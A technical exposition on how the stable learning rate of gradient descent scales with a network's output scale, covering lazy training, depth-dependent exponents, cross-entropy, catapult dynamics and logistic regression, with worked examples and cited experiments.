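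Lowering the learning rate does not make training as linear as scaling up the output does. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) compared unscaled networks at learning rates spanning four orders of magnitude with a network at α = 100. The slowest unscaled run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the same as the α = 100 run after rescaling. Measures of how linear the training was stayed close to 1 in the scaled run but fell to 0.9 in the slow one. Smaller steps make gradient descent follow the curved loss surface more closely, but they don't shorten the path the parameters take.

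Enlarging the initial weights has a different effect from multiplying the output by a constant. In the three-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies the output by eight. The slope of the output in any one weight depends on the weights of the other two layers, so ∇f grows only fourfold, and the Gauss-Newton term grows 16-fold under squared error. The largest stable learning rate therefore falls by a factor of 16, whereas multiplying the output by eight directly would reduce it by a factor of 64. The remaining factor of four arises because the weights are twice as large, so the same absolute step is half as large relative to them, and the second-order change in the loss depends on the square of the step.

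### When the model stays close to its linearisation

The α² law would be of little use if the curvature changed a great deal after the first few steps. Chizat and colleagues worked out when it does not. They asked what one small gradient step does to the loss and what it does to the model's slopes. Lazy training needs the loss to fall substantially while the slopes hardly change. For squared error, this happens if

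κ = (1/α) · ‖αf₀ − y‖ · ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

is much smaller than 1, where f₀ is the initial output and the double bars measure size. If the network is centred, the error ‖αf₀ − y‖ does not depend on α, so κ falls as 1/α.

κ is also the ratio of the Hessian's residual term, which has size α · ‖αf₀ − y‖ · ‖∇²f‖, to its Gauss-Newton term, which has size α²‖∇f‖². In the two-weight network with centring, κ is 1/(2α), or 0.005 at α = 100. Without centring, it approaches ½ as α grows.

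Chizat and colleagues then proved what happens over a whole stretch of training. The theorem concerns gradient flow on the objective with the 1/α² factor. It assumes a smooth model whose output starts at zero and a fixed training time T. As α grows,

- the parameters never move farther from their starting point than a constant times 1/α;
- the scaled output never differs from that of the linearised model by more than a constant times 1/α.

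The proof first bounds how far the parameters can move. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which is also the squared speed of the parameters. The integral of the squared speed over the run therefore cannot exceed the starting loss, which is R(0)/α² with the 1/α² factor included, so the parameters travel at most √(T · R(0))/α in time T. Because they move so little, the slopes ∇f also change by only about 1/α, and the gap between the scaled model and its linearisation grows at a rate of the same order.

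The constants depend on T, and in the general theorem they may grow exponentially with it. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues show that the gap in the outputs grows at most as the square of the number of steps. For losses such as squared error, both bounds also hold with no time limit if the model has enough parameters to change its outputs on the training examples independently and α is above a threshold. In that case, the predictions converge exponentially to the targets.

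The Gauss-Newton term depends on the slopes, which change by a relative amount of order 1/α during training, and the residual term is smaller than the Gauss-Newton term by a factor of the same order. The sharpness therefore changes by a relative amount of only about 1/α, so 2/λ_max measured before training remains the limit until the end. In the two-weight network, the sharpness changed by 16 percent at α = 10.

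Measurements support this. Geiger and colleagues found that the total change in the tangent kernel over training fell as 1/α in lazy networks. With rectified linear units, it fell only as 1/√α over an intermediate range, probably because the slopes of these units change abruptly at their kinks. Atanasov and colleagues found that the Hessian of lazy networks trained with squared error did not change during training, except in runs with learning rates just above the bound.

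A large α can greatly reduce accuracy. In Chizat and colleagues' experiments, a widened VGG-11 reached 89.7 percent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 61.7 percent at α = 10⁷. Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks, by contrast, generally did better in the lazy regime. For convolutional networks, at least, the law is most exact at scales that practitioners would rather avoid.

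### Cross-entropy

Under squared error, ℓ″ is always 1, but under cross-entropy it depends on the predicted probabilities, which depend on α. With two categories, ℓ″ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct category. With more categories, it is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is now the vector of predicted probabilities, and it behaves similarly.

A centred network starts with equal probabilities whatever the value of α. With two categories, ℓ″ is then ¼ on every example, so the Gauss-Newton term is exactly proportional to α². This proportionality may no longer hold once training begins. Suppose the score of the correct category leads by 1 on some example in a trained network, and let p be the probability of that category. At α = 1, α²p(1 − p) is 0.197. Raising α to 10 without retraining brings p so close to 1 that the product drops to 0.0045. The curvature on this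 example falls 43-fold, whereas under the α² law it would rise a hundredfold.

The law also holds for networks trained at different scales, as long as they are compared at the same stage of training. Agarwala and colleagues showed that in the linearised regime the scaled logits obey the same equation for every α if ηα² is fixed. Runs that start from the same scaled logits therefore have the same probabilities and the same ℓ″ at each step, so α² is again the only difference. In their experiments the learning curves coincided early on, then separated sooner for small α than for large, because the time a network stays in the linear regime is proportional to α when ηα² is fixed.

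Cross-entropy does change the learning-rate limit over the course of a run. As the network grows confident, ℓ″ shrinks, and late in training the sharpness falls. Cohen and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing ℓ″ from the Gauss-Newton term and finding that the largest eigenvalue of what remained kept rising to the end. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, proved that the residual term shrinks too. If the correct category has probability 1 − ε and the model's first and second derivatives stay bounded, both parts of the Hessian on that example are at most proportional to ε.

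A high learning rate can be risky at this stage even if the sharpness is low. The loss on a confident example is close to an exponential function of the parameters, so it is flat at the current point and can become steep a short distance away. Tang and colleagues found that, shortly before a loss spike in a small transformer learning modular division, the loss looked quadratic only in a region about as wide as a typical update. In their model, the width of this region is inversely proportional to the spread of the slopes of the logit differences. Raising α would narrow the region as 1/α. Under the inverse-square rule, the steps of gradient descent also shrink as 1/α, so large steps remain just as risky.

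The best learning rate under cross-entropy need not scale with α the way the limit does. For wide residual networks (image classifiers with shortcut connections between layers) on CIFAR-10, Agarwala and colleagues found that it fell only as 1/α, so raising α tenfold divides the best rate by 10, whereas the inverse-square rule would divide it by 100.

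## When does the inverse-square rule fail?

The inverse-square rule fails when the output scale α is small. A model with α = 0.01 has to change its unscaled output by 100 to move its prediction from 0 to 1. Its weights grow a lot in the process, which makes the output more sensitive to each weight. The sharpness at the end of training is much higher than the α² law predicts, so the rule's learning rates are far too high.

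### A network with two weights

The centred two-weight network from the previous section is small enough to show this exactly. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a target of 1, its loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(α(w₁w₂ − 1) − 1)²

Both weights start at 1, so they have equal gradients and stay equal. The loss reaches zero when w₁w₂ = 1 + 1/α, so each ends at √(1 + 1/α).

The error there is zero, which leaves only the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian. The slope of the prediction is αw₂ in the first weight and αw₁ in the second, and the sharpness is the sum of their squares:

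λ_max = α²(w₁² + w₂²) = 2α²(1 + 1/α) = 2α² + 2α

The inverse-square rule accounts for the 2α² term, and the growth of the weights adds the 2α term. Below α = 1, the 2α term is larger, so as α shrinks the bound grows roughly as 1/α instead of 1/α².

| α | Final value of each weight | Sharpness at the solution | Bound 2/λ_max | Inverse-square rule, extrapolated from α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 220 | 0.0091 | 0.005 |
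| 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.22 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 0.0202 | 99 | 5,000 |

At α = 10, the rule gives a largest stable learning rate that is too low by a factor of almost two, because the weights already grow somewhat in the reference case, α = 1. At α = 0.01, the rule's value is about 50 times too high.

At α = 0.1, gradient descent converges with η = 5 but diverges with η = 50, the value the inverse-square rule gives. With η = 5, the prediction goes from 0 to 0.13, 0.36, 0.71, 0.96 and 1.00 in the first five steps. With η = 50, the first step takes both weights from 1 to 6, the second to −69, and the third above 160,000.

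Measuring the sharpness before training gives a better but still inaccurate estimate. At the start, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2α² − α and α. When α is below 1, the larger is α, which comes entirely from the residual term. The bound at the start is therefore 2/α, or 20 at α = 0.1, about twice the bound at the solution. The tangent kernel is less accurate because it contains only the Gauss-Newton part, 2α². At α = 0.01, this part grows 101-fold during training, from 0.0002 to 0.0202.

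### More layers

Now let the network multiply L weights instead of two, with the same starting point and the same target. Each weight ends at (1 + 1/α)^(1/L). The slope of the prediction in any one weight is α times the product of the other L − 1 weights. Squaring the L slopes and adding them up gives

λ_max = Lα²(1 + 1/α)^(2 − 2/L)

For large α the bracket is close to 1, so the sharpness is about Lα² and the inverse-square rule holds. For small α the bracket is close to 1/α, and the exponents combine to 2 − (2 − 2/L) = 2/L. The sharpness is then about Lα^(2/L), and the largest stable learning rate is

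η ≈ (2/L) α^(−2/L)

With one layer the exponent is −2, because a linear model obeys the inverse-square rule at every scale. With two layers it is −1, and as the depth increases it approaches zero. In a deep network, lowering the output scale therefore buys very little extra learning rate:

| Layers L | Bound at α = 1 | Bound at α = 0.01 | Inverse-square rule at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 99 | 5,000 |
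| 3 | 0.26 | 14 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 1,300 |

With five layers, cutting α a hundredfold raises the limit only 19-fold.

Depth also makes the initial sharpness less informative. With two or more layers, it equals α if α is below 1. With five layers and α = 0.01, the sharpness rises from 0.01 to 0.81 at the solution, so a learning rate based on the initial sharpness would be about 80 times too high.

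Atanasov and colleagues derived the α^(−2/L) law from an almost identical model, which uses a single weight w L times to give the output w^L. Sharing the weight multiplies the curvature by another factor of L but doesn't change the exponent.

### No solution is flatter than this

The derivation so far covers only the solution with all the weights equal, but in this model a learning rate above 1/(α² + α) is unstable at every other solution too. As in the unscaled network, the sharpness at a solution increases with w₁² + w₂², which is smallest when the weights are equal, so the limit holds wherever training starts.

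The same is true of matrices. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, credit the general result to Mulayoff and Michaeli, who published it in 2020. Take L weight matrices whose product should equal a target matrix M, with the sum of squared errors over all entries as the loss. At every minimum, the sharpness is at least

2Lσ^(2 − 2/L)

where σ is the largest singular value of M, the greatest factor by which M stretches any vector. Setting σ = 1 + 1/α and multiplying the loss by α²/2 gives back the formula for L single weights.

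Kamber and Parhi found the exact sharpness at every minimum. With two matrices it is 2(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are their largest singular values, so the other singular values don't affect the largest stable learning rate. The minimum is flattest when s₁ = s₂.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves that sharpness is smallest at the "balanced" minimum, where neighbouring weight matrices have the same singular values. Kamber and Parhi correct part of this account. They agree that balanced minima are as flat as possible, but give an example of an unbalanced minimum that is equally flat. The disagreement matters little for the learning rate, because the minimum sharpness is the same in both accounts.

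In a direct test of the bound, gradient descent started 10⁻¹² away from a minimum, along the sharpest direction. The minimum consisted of three matrices whose product was exactly a random 10 × 20 target. With learning rates above 2/λ_max, the weights moved away from that minimum and usually reached another one. At or below 2/λ_max, gradient descent converged.

Gradient descent does not always diverge when the learning rate is slightly above the largest value at which the flattest solution is stable. In the two-weight network at α = 0.1, this limit is 9.1, but gradient descent with η = 10 ends in a cycle in which the prediction alternates between 0.63 and 1.27. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* describes the same kind of two-point cycle around the balanced minimum of deep linear networks.

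Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, proved a version for ordinary regression data. Their networks multiply an input vector by L weight matrices and then by a fixed vector p, which training leaves alone. The length of p acts as an output scale. With the mean squared error as the loss, every solution has a sharpness of at least

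2La · ‖w*‖^(2 − 2/L) · ‖p‖^(2/L)

Here w* is the best linear predictor of the targets, or the one with the smallest norm if there are several, and a is the average squared component of the inputs along w*. They also constructed a solution whose sharpness approaches this value as L grows, so the estimate is nearly exact for deep networks.

The exponent 2/L applies at large output scales as well as small ones when the network is not centred. Without centring, the two-weight network reaches its target when w₁w₂ = 1/α, and its flattest solution has a sharpness of 2α at every scale, or 20 at α = 10. With centring, w₁w₂ must exceed 1 however large α is, so the flattest solution at α = 10 has a sharpness of 220. The α² law at large scales therefore describes networks whose weights stay near their starting values, and centring is one way to keep them there.

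Marion and Chizat then trained deep linear networks with many combinations of learning rate η and initial weight size. Training succeeded below a critical learning rate and failed above it, and this rate was the same for a wide range of initial weights. Some successful runs started with a sharpness far above 2/η. As the depth L varied, the critical rate matched two divided by the smallest possible sharpness, so it fell roughly as 1/L.

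A minimum-sharpness theorem would have little bearing on practice if training usually ended at much sharper solutions. Such solutions always exist, because multiplying one weight matrix by a large number and dividing the next by the same number leaves the function unchanged and can make the sharpness arbitrarily high. Marion and Chizat proved that gradient flow from small initial weights reaches a solution whose sharpness is at most 4Λ/λ times the minimum, where Λ and λ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, that is a factor of four. The proof assumes more examples than input dimensions and covers only linear networks that output a single number.

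### Learning-rate maps of real networks

Atanasov and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments on whether nonlinear networks follow the same law. They varied γ, the inverse of the output scale, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ in half-decade steps. For each γ, they started with a learning rate η of 10¹⁰ or more, lowered it until a run converged, and then tried a range of smaller rates. They used these runs to map final performance over γ and η, with about 150 runs for a typical map on the smaller datasets.

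Atanasov and colleagues trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers (which split an image into patches and process them with attention layers), all of them centred. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, with squared error in some runs and cross-entropy in others. Training was online, meaning every step used a fresh batch of data. This removes the effects of fitting the same examples repeatedly but requires a lot of data. The datasets were a million handwritten digits generated by a diffusion model, a synthetic version of the CIFAR-10 image set with about six million images, and a smaller relative of ImageNet with random rotations and crops.

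On these maps, the largest learning rate at which networks train grows as γ² for small γ, which is the inverse-square rule. For large γ it grows as γ^(2/L), as in the model with L weights. The best learning rate follows the same two laws.

With cross-entropy loss and small γ, runs can recover from an early surge in loss, and the largest learning rate that still converges grows in proportion to γ rather than γ². This fits Agarwala and colleagues' finding that the best learning rate scales as 1/α.

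Atanasov and colleagues checked the exponent 2/L most carefully on feed-forward networks, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. They tested fully connected networks with two, three and four layers of weights and a four-layer convolutional network, and the slope changed with depth as predicted. The range of γ is wide enough to tell these depths apart. Between γ = 1 and γ = 10⁵, the predicted limit grows about 2,200-fold for three layers, where it is proportional to γ^(2/3), and about 320-fold for four layers, where it is proportional to γ^(1/2), which is a sevenfold difference.

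Experiments on a three-layer fully connected network and a four-layer convolutional network also tested exponents other than 2/L. When η grew as γ^(3/L), training diverged for γ above about 10⁴. When η grew as γ^(2/(L+1)), every run trained, but less efficiently than with γ^(2/L). This is good evidence that 2/L is the right exponent for these architectures.

The measured curvature also departs from the inverse-square rule. At the end of training, the largest Hessian eigenvalues of fully connected and convolutional networks fell as γ^(−2/L) for large γ, instead of as γ^(−2) in the lazy regime. In a lazy network trained with squared error on ten classes, ten eigenvalues were clearly larger than the rest, whereas in a rich network many eigenvalues grew large together, without a distinct top group.

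However, the Hessian measurements support the exponent less strongly than the maps do. In the large-γ runs, the sharpness rose during training until it was close to 2/η, so setting η proportional to γ^(2/L) would almost automatically make the final sharpness proportional to γ^(−2/L).

Residual networks behaved differently from the other networks under the same parameterisation. Their scaling changed as Atanasov and colleagues added blocks, and in very deep ones the largest stable learning rate at large γ was proportional to γ. Dividing each residual block's contribution by the square root of the depth made the scaling much more stable across depths. A plausible explanation is that the shortcut connections let the signal skip layers, so the output is no longer a product of L factors and the L in the formula should not be the number of layers. The same doubt about L applies to vision transformers.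 Their maps had the same general form, but this does not establish the exponent 2/L for them.

The value of α at which the slope changes depends on how the network normalises its output. In the model with L weights, the slope changes around α = 1. The networks in the maps divide the sum over the last hidden layer by its width N, and their slope changes around γ = 1. If a network divides by √N, the change happens at α = 1/√N, which is about 0.03 for a width of 1,024. Wider networks can use a smaller α before the slope changes because more units contribute to the change in output, so each unit changes less.

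Karkada finds the same boundary by analysing the first training steps. In a network of width n with the 1/√n normalisation, dividing the output by γ and setting the learning rate to γ² gives stable training as long as γ is no larger than about √n. With a larger γ, the first step aligns the weights so strongly with their inputs that they magnify the next gradient. In Karkada's experiments with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, training with γ above this limit became unstable, and the instability worsened with width.

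### When the learning rate is too small to train

At small output scales, the learning rate also has a lower limit, because the initial slope is so shallow that a network trained for T steps at too low a rate may not learn anything.

For small γ, the gradient is proportional to 1/γ. One small step lowers the loss by η times the squared length of the gradient, which is proportional to η/γ², so the loss falls appreciably within T steps only if η is at least about γ²/T. The largest stable learning rate is also proportional to γ², so it is about T times the smallest workable one, whatever the value of γ.

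For large γ, the weights have to grow before the loss can fall. In the model with L equal weights, the error stays close to 1 during this phase, and each weight grows at a rate of

dw/dt = (η/γ) w^(L−1)

where t counts the steps. With two layers the growth is exponential, and the weights are large enough after about (γ/2η) ln γ steps. With three or more layers the solution is

w^(−(L−2)) = 1 − (L−2)ηt/γ

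The right-hand side reaches zero after γ/((L−2)η) steps. The weights hardly move until shortly before then, when they grow rapidly. Real networks show the same pattern at large γ. Atanasov and colleagues found a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop, sometimes with further drops after it. When they plotted the loss against ηt/γ, the curves for different γ coincided early in training. The networks' internal features were already aligning with the task during the plateau.

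The smallest useful learning rate is therefore about γ/T for large γ, with an extra factor of ln γ for two layers. It grows faster than the upper limit, γ^(2/L), if L is above two, so the two limits eventually meet. Setting γ/T equal to γ^(2/L) gives the largest γ at which the network can train at all:

γ_max = T^(L/(L−2))

With five layers and 1,000 steps, this is 1,000^(5/3), or 10⁵. Keeping the constants of the model gives the following window:

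| γ (five layers, 1,000 steps) | Smallest useful η | Largest stable η |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.033 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 330 | 100 |

At γ = 10⁶, any learning rate high enough for gradient descent to leave the plateau in time is too high for it to settle at the solution. The formula gives a limit on γ of about 5,600 for ten layers, and the limit approaches T for very deep networks. With two layers there is practically no limit.

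The formula describes the trend but doesn't reliably predict γ_max for a particular network, because any constant it omits is raised to the power L/(L−2). If a real network needs ten times as many steps as the model, γ_max falls a hundredfold at four layers and a thousandfold at three. The measured maps have the predicted triangular region at large γ. After 1,000 steps on the handwritten digits, only networks with two layers of weights could train at arbitrarily large γ, and the trainable region shrank with each added layer. Longer training enlarged this region.

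In the online experiments, networks with a large γ usually matched or exceeded the accuracy of those with γ = 1 if they trained for long enough, but did worse over short runs because many had not yet left the plateau. An experimenter who set the learning rate by the inverse-square rule would instead see the large-γ networks diverge, and could wrongly conclude that small output scales do not work.

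### What the first steps reveal

Early in training, the sharpness already changes in opposite directions at large and small output scales. In *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) set the output scale of fully connected networks of width w to √w, 1 or 1/√w, which are about 23, 1 and 0.044 at a width of 512. They trained on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent and squared error. They wrote each learning rate as c divided by the initial sharpness, so the stability bound at the start of training is c = 2.

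At the scales √w and 1, the sharpness fell early in training. At 1/√w, it rose and later oscillated around 2/η. When the size of the initial output was fixed directly, the sharpness likewise fell if the output started large relative to the labels and rose if it started small.

These networks were not centred, which suggests that, as in the uncentred two-weight network, their weights must shrink if the output starts too large and grow if it starts too small. A learning-rate bound calculated from the initial sharpness is therefore likely to be too high for a small output, just as it is too low for a large one.

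The largest multiple c at which training did not diverge also depended on scale and width. In narrower networks it was higher at the scale √w but lower at 1/√w. A multiple that works for one network can therefore fail for a network of another width, even if both use the same formula for the output scale. Centring, which sets the initial output to zero, removed part of this variation. With it, the loss began to rise at c close to 2 for every depth and width that Kalra and Barkeshli tested.

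## Can gradient descent succeed with a learning rate above the bound?

Gradient descent can converge with a learning rate above 2/λ_max, because the bound assumes that the curvature and the learning rate stay constant. If the curvature falls quickly enough as the parameters move, a rate that was too high at the start becomes stable. Taking a few steps with a rate above the bound can also speed up a run that mostly stays below it.

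### The catapult

A surge in the loss can itself reduce the curvature. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, called this the catapult effect and analysed it in a network simple enough to follow exactly. The network has n hidden units, no activation function and a single training example with input 1. Its output is

f = n^(−1/2) v·u

where u lists the weights into the hidden units and v the weights out of them. The target is 0, so the loss is ½f². The slope of f in v is u/√n, and its slope in u is v/√n, so one step of gradient descent gives

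v ← v − (ηf/√n) u
u ← u − (ηf/√n) v

Let λ be the squared length of the output's gradient, (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. This is the only entry of the tangent kernel, and it equals the sharpness when the error is zero. Multiplying out the new v·u and the new squared lengths gives two exact updates:

f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f
λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

Without the terms containing 1/n, λ would stay constant and f would follow the rule for a quadratic with curvature λ. In a wide network those terms are tiny at first and matter only once f² is comparable to n.

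The second update shows why 4 is a special value. If ηλ is below 4, every step lowers the curvature, and if it is above 4, every step raises it. Together with the usual threshold of 2, this gives three ranges for the learning rate. The table shows one example of each for n = 100, a starting curvature λ₀ of 2 and a starting output of 1:

| η | ηλ₀ | Output f at successive steps | Final curvature λ |
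|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1, −0.79, 0.62, −0.47, 0.36 | 1.95 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1, −1.98, 3.74, −5.88, 4.47, 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 1, −3.94, 12.2, 50.9, about 7,000 | grows without limit |

When the learning rate is below 2/λ₀, the output shrinks before it can change the curvature, and training is lazy. Above 4/λ₀, the curvature grows along with the output and the run diverges.

At η = 1.5, between the two limits, the output at first roughly doubles at each step, as it would on a quadratic. The loss rises from 0.5 to 17 in three steps. Over the first five steps, λ falls from 2 to 1.99, 1.93, 1.69, 0.93 and 0.16, dropping below 2/η ≈ 1.33 at the fourth. The fifth step cuts the output from 4.47 to 0.22, and each later step shrinks it by about a quarter. Training ends at a minimum whose curvature is less than a tenth of the initial value.

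If ηλ₀ is below 4, the output f cannot diverge. The squared lengths of two vectors always add up to at least twice their dot product, so |f| is at most √n λ/2. Under this condition λ never increases, so f stays bounded. Each step also lowers λ by at least a fixed multiple of f². Since λ cannot go below zero, the sum of f² over all steps is finite, and f must tend to zero.

The output must grow to about √n, where n is the network's width, before the curvature falls appreciably. It grows by a constant factor per step, so the number of steps this takes increases only with the logarithm of the width. When ηλ₀ is 3, a network with 10,000 hidden units needs three or four more steps than one with 100.

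The size of the surge does not predict the quality of the final solution. A catapult starts with λ above 2/η, but unless f happens to land exactly on zero, it can converge only if λ ends at or below 2/η.

### Catapults in larger networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the predicted limits 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel before training, on deeper networks with activation functions. They used squared error and stochastic gradient descent without momentum. The networks included a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 2,048 rectified linear units, trained on handwritten digits, and a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

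When the learning rate η was below 2/λ₀, the curvature stayed constant early in training. When η was between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the curvature fell below 2/η, although in the Wide ResNet it rose first. The surge in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. The lower limit, 2/λ₀, agrees with Kalra and Barkeshli's later measurements on centred networks.

Networks with rectified linear units trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the predicted limit of 4/λ₀. A network with the smooth activation tanh stopped training near 4/λ₀. For the fully connected network, 2/λ₀ was 6.25, so the largest workable rate would be about 37. Lewkowycz and colleagues conjectured that 12/λ₀ is typical for rectified linear units, but they had no derivation for it. They also mostly used one random initialisation per experiment, so their results give little information about how much the limit varies between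 runs.

After the surge, the networks became lazy again. Lewkowycz and colleagues replaced a network with its linear approximation after ten training steps and continued training. The approximation matched the full network's accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀. A linear approximation made before training would diverge at rates that high.

When every run had the same number of steps, the best test accuracy came from rates above 2/λ₀, close to the maximum. That comparison favours large rates, because runs with small rates may not have had time to finish training. When η times the number of steps was held equal instead, the Wide ResNet still did best above 2/λ₀, but a convolutional network's accuracy was flat up to the maximum rate.

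Later experiments confirmed the mechanism in networks with several layers. *Catapults in SGD* (2023) split the loss into the part along the top five eigenvectors of the tangent kernel and the rest, and found that the spike occurred in the top part, both in five-layer fully connected networks and in convolutional networks. A single large eigenvalue can thus cause the whole spike, as one steep direction does in a quadratic loss.

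The limit of 4/λ₀ turned out to be less general. Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, studied networks with one hidden layer and activations made of two straight lines. With one training example whose target is 0, the squared length of all the weights changes by

ηf²(ηλ − 4)

per step. In the network without activation functions, λ is this squared length divided by n, so the two quantities fall together. With other activations, λ can rise while the weights shrink. Starting with ηλ₀ below 4 ensures only that the first step shrinks the weights, and a later increase in λ could still cause divergence. Meltzer and Liu therefore proved convergence under a stricter condition, η < 4/(C‖θ₀‖²), where θ₀ is the list of initial weights and C is a constant for which λ never exceeds C‖θ‖².

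This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A network whose activation has slope 1 on the positive side and ½ on the negative side converged at ηλ₀ = 4.5, although its weights grew before they shrank. For rectified linear units, Meltzer and Liu proved convergence for learning rates up to 4/λ₀ with a single one-dimensional example, and left the range from 4/λ₀ to 12/λ₀ open. In their experiments on 128 images of zeros and ones, training in that range could end with larger weights than it started with, so the fall in weight size that explains the simple catapult cannot fully explain how these networks behave. Meltzer and Liu also observed that more units output zero as the learning rate rose, and conjectured that this is why the networks still did well on new images.

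A catapult also needs a flatter solution that gradient descent can reach. A very deep chain of equal weights is already heading for its flattest solution, so it has no flatter one to move to. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) calculates what happens to such a chain as the learning rate increases. Below 0.72 times the bound at the solution, the loss falls at every step. Between 0.72 and 1 times the bound, the loss can rise temporarily before the run converges. Just above the bound, the output alternates between two values. As the learning rate increases further, the output goes through cycles whose lengths keep doubling, and from 1.33 times the bound onwards it becomes chaotic for many learning rates.

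Close to the upper limit, the outcome can depend on tiny differences in the initial weights. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) derives the exact critical rate for problems in which the product of two lists of weights must match a number. At this rate, an arbitrarily small change in the initial weights can lead to a solution with arbitrarily large weights or to a saddle point. One successful run near the limit is therefore weak evidence that the same learning rate will work from another starting point.

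### Larger output scales make larger catapults

In the catapult network, the factor n^(−1/2) is an output scale. Replacing it by a general α gives f = α v·u and λ = α²(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), and the updates become

f ← (1 − ηλ + η²α²f²) f
λ ← λ + ηα²f²(ηλ − 4)

The limits are still 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀. For fixed initial weights, λ₀ is proportional to α², so both limits obey the inverse-square rule.

Suppose η = η₀/α². The extra term in the first update is then η₀²(f/α)², which matters only once the output f is comparable to α. In the second update, the relative change in the curvature λ also depends on f/α. A network with a larger output scale must therefore produce a proportionally larger output before its curvature falls. If the output starts at the same size, the loss rises for longer, and its peak grows roughly as α².

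The next table shows this for a starting output of 1, a target of 0, weights with a combined squared length of 2 and η = 1.5/α²:

| α | Peak size of the output | Steps to the peak | Peak loss (0.5 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 3 | 17 |
| 100 | 57 | 7 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 607 | 10 | 184,000 |

The first row has the same outputs as the earlier example with 100 hidden units. All three runs converge with an initial learning rate 1.5 times the bound. A rule that stops a run once its loss has grown a hundredfold would reject two of them.

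Atanasov and colleagues observed the same trend in real networks. In fully connected networks trained with squared error, the surge grew as γ, the inverse of the output scale, shrank. Convolutional networks and vision transformers trained with cross-entropy behaved similarly. No catapults occurred in the sweeps at large γ.

The width of the catapult range depends on the loss function. Under squared error, both ends of the range are proportional to γ². In the network above, the upper end is twice the lower one at every scale, and Atanasov and colleagues' experiments also showed a narrow band around γ². Under cross-entropy, the lower end is still proportional to γ², but the upper end is proportional to γ, as in the learning-rate maps. At an output scale of 100, where γ is 0.01, catapults therefore occur at learning rates from about 0.0001 to 0.01, apart from constant factors. At a scale of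 1,000, the upper end is about a thousand times the lower one.

The difference comes from the slope of each loss when the output is very wrong. The slope of squared error grows with the error, so the steps lengthen as the output grows. The slope of cross-entropy in any one logit is never more than 1 in size, so a step moves the parameters by at most roughly ηα times the length of ∇f. If η is proportional to 1/α², this distance is about 1/α, and the weights barely change when α is large. A step becomes comparable in size to the weights only when η is near 1/α, and the run can diverge at larger η.

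Atanasov and colleagues checked the reasoning by simulating a network with two parameters. Recovery was so slow under cross-entropy that they needed about 30,000 steps, compared with 1,000 under squared error, and some runs in the catapult range had still not settled. So a learning rate can be low enough to avoid divergence but too high to be useful in a run of ordinary length.

### Logistic regression on separable data

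The model can even be linear if the loss flattens out. Logistic regression classifies examples into two categories by the sign of w·x, using the loss

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ xᵢ·w))

where n is now the number of examples and each label yᵢ is 1 or −1. This is cross-entropy with two categories. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly. In that case, making w longer always makes the predictions more confident, so the loss approaches zero but no finite w reaches it.

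If every input has length at most 1, the sharpness is at most ¼ everywhere, and the descent lemma guarantees that the loss falls for η below 8. The sharpness is also never greater than the loss. If the model gives the wrong category probability q, the curvature on one example is at most q(1 − q), while the loss is −ln(1 − q), which is at least q. Better predictions therefore allow a larger learning rate.

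For example, suppose there are two training examples, which are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, −0.3) after each is multiplied by its label. The sharpness at w = 0 is about 0.115, so 2/λ_max is about 17. Gradient descent with η = 100 starts at w = 0 with a loss of 0.69. The first step moves w to (10, 15), which misclassifies the second example, and the loss rises to 1.29. The second step moves w to about (19.2, 1.1), which classifies both examples correctly, and the loss falls to 0.019. The sharpness is now about 0.004 and 2/λ_max is about 460, so a learning rate of 100 is stable.

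Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that gradient descent with any constant learning rate eventually drives the logistic loss to zero on separable data, but that the exponential loss, exp(−y x·w), can diverge at large rates. Both losses flatten out on correct predictions, but the slope of the exponential loss grows without limit on wrong ones. Fading curvature is therefore not enough for convergence at large rates, because the steps must also stay bounded after a mistake.

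The earlier theorem that gradient descent does not settle at overly sharp minima does not apply here, because the loss has no minimum at any finite point. The descent lemma does apply, but its learning rate limit of 8 is only a sufficient condition.

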